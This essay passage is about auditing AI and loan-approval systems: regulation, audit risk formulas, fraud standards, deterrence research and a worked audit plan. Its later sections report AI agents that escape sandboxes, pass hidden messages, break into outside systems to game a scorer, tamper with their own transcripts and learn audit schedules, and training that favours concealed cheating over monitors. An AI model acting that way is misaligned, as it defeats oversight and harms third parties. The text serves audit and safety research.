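For most high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, as do some products that already needed one, such as medical devices. Public authorities can also investigate. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would delay the duties for uses such as credit scoring until as late as December 2027, so lenders have to confirm which date applies.

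The EU's code of practice covers insiders more clearly. Developers that sign it must define which threats their security should withstand, including threats from their own staff. The code provides for outside reviewers in some circumstances, but it does not require a yearly independent audit of every signatory's controls.

SB 53 also explicitly covers insiders, since it addresses modification of weights by "internal or external parties". It would not cover an engineer who changed only the system prompt, because the weights would stay the same. Developers must follow the practices they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies the power to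 verify their claims. It adds that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

Illinois went further by requiring large AI companies to undergo independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The audits cover safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). An auditor could satisfy such a requirement superficially by confirming that the company has a plan and follows it, or more usefully by testing who can get around the plan.

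### Obstacles and proposed remedies

The auditors interviewed by Zweers and colleagues stressed one obstacle, a shortage of skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form teams with specialists in security and machine learning, and that the industry create an accreditation programme for auditors. The Dutch audit shows that some of the work needs no such specialists, since an ordinary IT auditor can check whether a former employee's account still works.

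Auditors also have trouble keeping up because AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. This is a bigger problem for tests of models than for questions about access rights, which have changed little in decades. But a map of access rights goes out of date whenever someone joins, leaves or receives a new permission. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing major events such as new releases when they happen, and monitoring settings automatically all the time.

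Companies may refuse access to protect trade secrets. Safety auditors in other industries often struggle to obtain evidence because they depend on the audited company's cooperation, and Mökander expects intellectual property and privacy laws to cause AI auditors similar trouble. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on the company's premises or use monitored devices, so that sensitive material does not leave the company. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

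Researchers are also developing ways to verify claims about a model without revealing the model itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a May 2026 workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it. Some related tools already work on a small scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models outside commercial use.

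Protecting trade secrets is a weaker excuse for refusing a diagnosis than for refusing a full examination of the model. To learn who can alter the weights, an auditor needs the list of accounts, the approval rules and the change records, but not the weights.

An auditor who tests controls by trying to bypass them could also face a lawsuit, or an argument like the one between Anthropic and Cathedral. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

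Payment is harder to fix, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who asks awkward questions. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who rely on a few large clients. They propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also want a body like the PCAOB to supervise the auditors.

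Auditors who were public employees would not depend on the organisations they audit for income. The Netherlands Court of Audit, for example, could criticise the police without risking the loss of a client. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors under public supervision, because most governments struggle to recruit and retain enough experts and to keep up with the industry. Their argument is persuasive for frontier models, but much less so for simple algorithms like most of the nine in the Dutch audit.

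Finally, a published map could help an attacker. If a report named the lender's log server and the engineer who can edit it, a criminal would know whose password to steal. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or an edited version. The Dutch Court similarly named the agencies with weak access controls but did not publish a list of the accounts. If the auditor or a regulator edited the public version and stated what kind of information was removed, the company would have less opportunity to hide embarrassing findings.

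The map should also include the auditor's own account, especially if that account can copy the weights. The company can reduce the risk by providing read-only accounts, logging what the auditors do, and closing the accounts when the audit ends.

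## Using both in one audit

After mapping the ways to interfere with a system, an auditor still has to decide where to search and how much. Financial auditors have a formula for the amount. The less they can rely on a company's controls, the more they have to test for themselves.

### The audit risk model

The formula is called the audit risk model:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the auditor approves them anyway. It is the product of three other risks:

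- Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that a material misstatement arises in the first place, ignoring the company's controls.
- Control risk (CR) is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or correct it.
- Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's own tests then miss it.

The auditor can only estimate inherent risk and control risk, because they depend on the company. Detection risk depends on the auditor's work, so the auditor sets a target for audit risk and works out how low detection risk must be to meet it.

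Suppose the target audit risk is 5%, inherent risk is 0.8 and control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the auditor discovers that the controls are worthless, control risk rises to 1 and detection risk must fall to 6.25%.

The sampling formula converts these percentages into a number of files to check. If 1% of a lender's loan files show a sign of wrongdoing, a random sample of 207 files has a 12.5% chance of including none of them. To reduce that chance to 6.25%, the auditor needs 276 files, so learning that the controls are worthless adds 69 files to the search.

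These numbers are less precise than they look. Another auditor might put control risk at 0.7 instead of 0.5 and test 241 files. Zweers and colleagues accept that targeting the riskiest areas has worked in financial auditing, but warn that many of the traditional warning signs do not apply easily to AI systems. An auditor of such a system has even less basis for choosing between 0.5 and 0.7.

With a 5% audit risk, the share of approved accounts that are wrong can be higher than 5%. If 100 companies have worthless controls and an inherent risk of 0.8, 80 have misstated accounts, and the auditors miss five of them. They also approve the 20 sound sets of accounts, so five of the 25 approvals, or 20%, are wrong. If control risk is 0.5 instead, five of 65 approvals are wrong, or about 8%. A clean result is therefore less reliable at the company with worthless controls, even after the larger sample.

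### When one person controls the act and the records

Contrary to the model's assumption, the auditor can't reduce detection risk by working harder if the person who commits the fraud can also alter the records being tested. If the lender's manager can lower the approval score and remove every trace of the change from the records, they will look normal whether the auditor checks 207 of them or all of them, so detection risk is 100%. With an inherent risk of 80% and worthless controls, audit risk is also 80%.

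Partial concealment also increases the number of files the auditor must check. If the manager can hide nine in ten of the signs, only 0.1% of the files still show one, and the auditor needs about 2,770 files instead of 276. The auditor seldom knows what share of the signs is missing.

A better response is to find a record that the manager cannot access, such as the bank's list of payments to borrowers. ISA 240 applies similar reasoning to journal entries, the individual items in a company's books. Auditors who test these entries must also obtain evidence that the set is complete, because a sample reveals nothing about entries that somebody left off the list.

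### The order of work in ISA 240

Under the revised ISA 240, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants reproduces in full, auditors first identify the conditions that make fraud possible and use them to plan the search for it. They then use the results of the search to correct their view of those conditions.

The senior members of the team first discuss how someone could commit and conceal fraud at this company. They consider the company's culture, the pressures on its staff and the ways managers could override controls. At the lender, they would ask how someone could push a bad loan through. They would also ask what that person would do next to avoid being caught, so that they know which records not to rely on.

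Auditors then gather evidence about fraud risk factors. They ask managers, directors and internal auditors what they know of any fraud, find out how the company handles whistleblowers' reports, and compare managers' past estimates with what happened later. If managers have underestimated bad loans three years running, this year's estimate needs closer examination. Auditors must treat every fraud risk they identify as significant. They also start by presuming that revenue carries a risk of fraud.

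Auditors design tests to address these risks. ISA 240 requires some unpredictability in what they test, when they test it and how much, and forbids them to design tests that favour evidence supporting the managers' account. However they assess the risks, they must test journal entries, including some from the end of the period, and consider whether large, unusual transactions have a believable business purpose.

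Near the end of the audit, the auditors decide whether their original risk assessments still hold and whether they have enough evidence. If they have found a misstatement caused by fraud, they must look for the control weakness that allowed it and reconsider evidence they had already accepted. For example, if they discover a forged approval in week five, they should recheck the approvals they accepted in week two.

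### The chance of being caught

Searching can also change the conditions for fraud, because it deters people who expect to be caught. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured this effect in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build gravel roads with public money.

Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken told randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly check theirs. After the roads were finished, engineers dug holes in them to measure the sand, rock and gravel. Survey teams collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Because some material always goes missing during construction, the researchers also built four short test roads with known quantities of material to measure the normal loss.

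The share of spending that was missing was 27.7% in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages certain of one. This estimated fall of 8.5 percentage points is imprecise, and it was 4.8 points in one of Olken's other calculations. When Olken included smaller structures such as culverts and retaining walls, the fall was about nine points in every calculation.

The threat of an audit seems to account for most of the effect. Auditors visited some villages during construction and the others only after the engineers had taken their measurements, but Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. The threat worked even though the audit agency was often considered corrupt, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*.

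Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural violations, such as missing receipts, and seldom proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. In those villages, Olken estimated that only about 6% of the spending was missing. An audit that is sure to happen may therefore deter little if the people who cheat do not expect to suffer for it.

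Procedural findings such as missing receipts helped show where theft was more likely, though they do not prove it. Villages that the auditors rated better on administration tended to have less money missing, while the auditors' ratings of the physical work showed no such link.

The audits may also have shifted some corruption into other forms. Officials in the audited villages gave more road jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. Olken notes that the officials might have had honest reasons, such as trusting relatives to work harder. An auditor who blocks one form of corruption should still look at related forms that the audit does not cover.

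### When a better map leads to less searching

Auditors might also respond to a better diagnosis by doing less. *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process* (Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger, 2025), from the University of Magdeburg, models an auditor with an AI tool that rates a company's controls as strong or weak, sometimes wrongly. Committing fraud takes the manager extra effort when the controls are strong. The auditor sees the rating and decides how hard to search.

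Suppose half of the companies have strong controls and the tool rates 80% of companies correctly. One choice of costs and penalties that fits the model gives these results for 1,000 companies:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Companies where the manager commits fraud | 200 | 186 |
| Frauds that the auditor misses | 100 | 100 |
| Share of frauds that the auditor misses | 50% | 54% |
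| Average effort, compared with no tool | 100% | 88% |

The number of missed frauds stays the same because the auditor stops searching when a little more effort would cost more than the reputational damage it would prevent. At that point, the overall chance of an undetected fraud is c / (bD), where c is the cost of a unit of effort, b is how effectively effort finds fraud, and D is the damage a missed fraud does to the auditor's reputation. The tool deters some managers from fraud but doesn't change c, b or D, so the auditor responds by searching less.

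Real auditors have less freedom to cut back, since standards require some tests regardless of the risk. The model also assumes that managers cannot mislead the tool, a limitation that Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger acknowledge. A manager who could feed it tidy data might get weak controls rated as strong and so attract less attention. An auditor can guard against both problems by using the ratings to decide where to search, while doing the same amount of searching overall.

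### AI agents that can hide what they do

Some audits have to deter AI agents as well as people. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that can break a rule and then hide the evidence. It finds that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn in advance what will be audited, and the developer can make the penalty as large as necessary.

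Suppose breaking the rule earns the agent one unit of reward, the developer audits 1 task in 100, and an audit reveals a violation half the time. The agent then has a 1 in 200 chance of getting caught, so with a penalty above 200 units, it loses more than it gains on average by breaking the rule. A company could hardly fine an employee 200 times what they stole, but a developer can set a penalty of any size in an agent's training.

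If the agent can erase the evidence for 0.2 units, it gains 0.8 units at no risk, and no penalty will deter it. A similar problem arises if the agent can use 0.1 units to find out which tasks the developer will audit, because it can then behave well on those and cheat on the rest. The developer would have to audit at least 90% of tasks to make this unprofitable, however severe the penalty. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that learns the schedule.

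More auditing deters some agents, but those that still break the rule have more reason to hide it. Gans and Holden show that the share of violations auditors catch can fall as they audit more. So if a developer doubles its audits and finds fewer violations, the agents may be behaving better or hiding more of their violations.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar conclusion about training. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 unless a monitor detects it. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, and concealment subtracts 0.1 whether or not it works. Before any other deductions, open cheating earns 0.1 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.5. Training will favour concealment if honest work earns less than 0.5, as it does on a task the model cannot solve. The developer would then see fewer alarms, even if the model cheated as often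 as before.

To tell the difference, Hochberg proposes a second monitor that is not used in training and has different blind spots. Developers can also discourage cheating by removing the reward for it, or by rewarding a model for honestly reporting that it cannot solve a task.

All this assumes that penalties affect what the agent does, which may not be true. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one AI agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. It was instructed to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as more conflict. Gans and Holden avoid this problem by assuming that the developer writes the penalty into the agent's objective. An outside auditor can't do that, but can still deter the people who run the agent.

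### Why the records come first

An auditor should therefore secure the records before expanding the search. If someone can alter the records, extra tests achieve little, and expecting them may lead that person to conceal more. Once the records are secure, each test is more likely to reveal wrongdoing, and anyone who expects a test has more reason to behave.

Securing the records openly could warn a wrongdoer to delete them, so the auditor should copy them before announcing anything. In an emergency, such as when an employee reports that money is leaving the company today, somebody should stop the payments at once without waiting for the copy. The auditor needs backups or records from outside the company to recover any entries deleted before the copy.

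### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work in isolation found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

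Many of the agents already had the answers they needed but had obtained them by cheating. They had read a description of ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they got each answer, so they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. But OpenAI's scorer never checked how they got their answers.

Gans and Holden blame the size of the penalty and the timing of the audit. The agents expected to be disqualified, so they stood to lose at most the credit for the task. An agent with an impossible task could not earn that credit honestly, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. OpenAI had also fixed the scoring method in advance, which made the method worth learning about. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

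An auditor who mapped the conditions beforehand might have found other weaknesses. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One team had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Their staff rebuilt the affected server and, as a side effect, cleared the messages. The rebuild was a reasonable repair, but anyone who wanted the messages later would have needed a copy made beforehand.

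Two staff members of METR, an evaluation organisation, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

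The investigators had to find out how far they could trust the records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, selected for signs of the intrusion. It later added nearly 1,200 more, selected because the agents had used the message board. To check whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps.

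They also checked whether agents had altered the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made some of its actions look different from what they were. Every case they found was a small, obvious test of the method, but they could not rule out subtler ones. According to Hochberg, OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts.

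The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents and used about $400,000 of computing. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. A model that had no part in the incident would have been a better choice, if one of similar ability had been available.

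Other tests give a rough idea of how reliable such reading is. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had several models read agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a setting that falsely flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the cases where a model hid its abilities. At that rate, 1,300 innocent transcripts would produce about 65 false alarms, which people could check.

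The outside investigation was mostly detection. Its agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate, so the public account of both comes mainly from OpenAI. An audit that combined detection and diagnosis would have let the investigators test the repairs too.

### A plan for a loan-approval model

Suppose the lender's board hires an outside auditor to find out whether anyone interfered with its loan-approval model last year, and whether anyone could do so next year. The lender made 12,000 loans. The audit team includes a specialist in IT controls and one in machine learning.

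The team starts by copying the settings log, the change records, the list of accounts, the approved version of the model and all backups, before the lending staff know about the audit. It also asks the bank directly for a list of payments to borrowers. If the live log later differs from the copy, the auditor will know somebody has edited it.

Next, the team discusses who could gain from interfering and how they would hide it, and draws the access map. It checks the map by attempting harmless changes. The results determine the search:

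| Possible wrongdoing | What the map shows | What the auditor searches |
|---|---|---|
| A manager lowers the approval score to earn a bonus | The manager can change the score and edit the log | All 12,000 loans, plus the backups |
| An engineer plants false training records that favour a broker | A second person must approve new data, and neither can edit the record of changes | The record of changes, and how each broker's clients have repaid |
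| A loan officer enters false incomes | A second officer is supposed to check each income, but usually does not | 276 random files, compared with employers' records |
| Someone approves a loan against the model's recommendation | Staff must write down a reason, but nobody reviews it | Every such loan, because there are few |

The auditor matches the bank's payments to the loan files to check that none are missing, then draws the sample without the lender's help. Zweers and colleagues describe how organisations can hide discrimination from auditors by choosing which data to show them, and a dishonest lender could hide fraud the same way.

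The auditor should use a proper random number generator for the draw. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers asked AI agents to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for review. The agents picked 78 requests in 2,304 answers, and every choice followed a simple rule, such as picking request numbers divisible by 100. Anyone who knew the rule and controlled the request numbers could have avoided review.

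The auditor can search for changes to the approval score without sampling, because a computer can run all 12,000 applications through the approved model and flag every loan that scored too low. Suppose it flags 31. Staff had recorded reasons for 19 of them, which the auditor confirms. The other 12 all date from the same month. The log shows no change to the approval score, but a backup from that month contains a lower one.

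This is strong evidence that someone lowered the score and that the log is incomplete. The map shows that either the manager or an IT administrator could have changed the score and deleted the entry, so the auditor cannot yet say who did it. The auditor informs the board, since ISA 240 requires auditors who suspect management fraud to tell those who oversee the managers. Investigators can then examine sign-in records, messages and bonus payments. The auditor also rechecks every earlier conclusion that relied on the log.

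Comparing 276 files with employers' records turns up no false incomes, but a sample of that size has about a 6% chance of missing a problem that affects 1% of files.

The final report keeps the findings separate:

- *What the search found.* Twelve loans scored below the approved minimum without a recorded reason, and a backup shows a lower minimum that month.
- *What the map found.* Two roles can each change the score and delete the record of it.
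- *What remains unknown.* The auditor has not established who lowered the score, and cannot rule out other changes that left no trace in the loans or backups.

The report recommends sending each log entry to a store that neither role can edit, and no longer tying the manager's bonus to the number of approvals. The lender makes both changes, and the auditor tries to get around the new log before accepting that it works. The lender also tells its staff that someone will compare the live score with the approved one at random, undisclosed times. At the next audit, the auditor checks early on for loans that staff approved against the model's recommendation, because anyone who can no longer change the score unnoticed may override the model instead.
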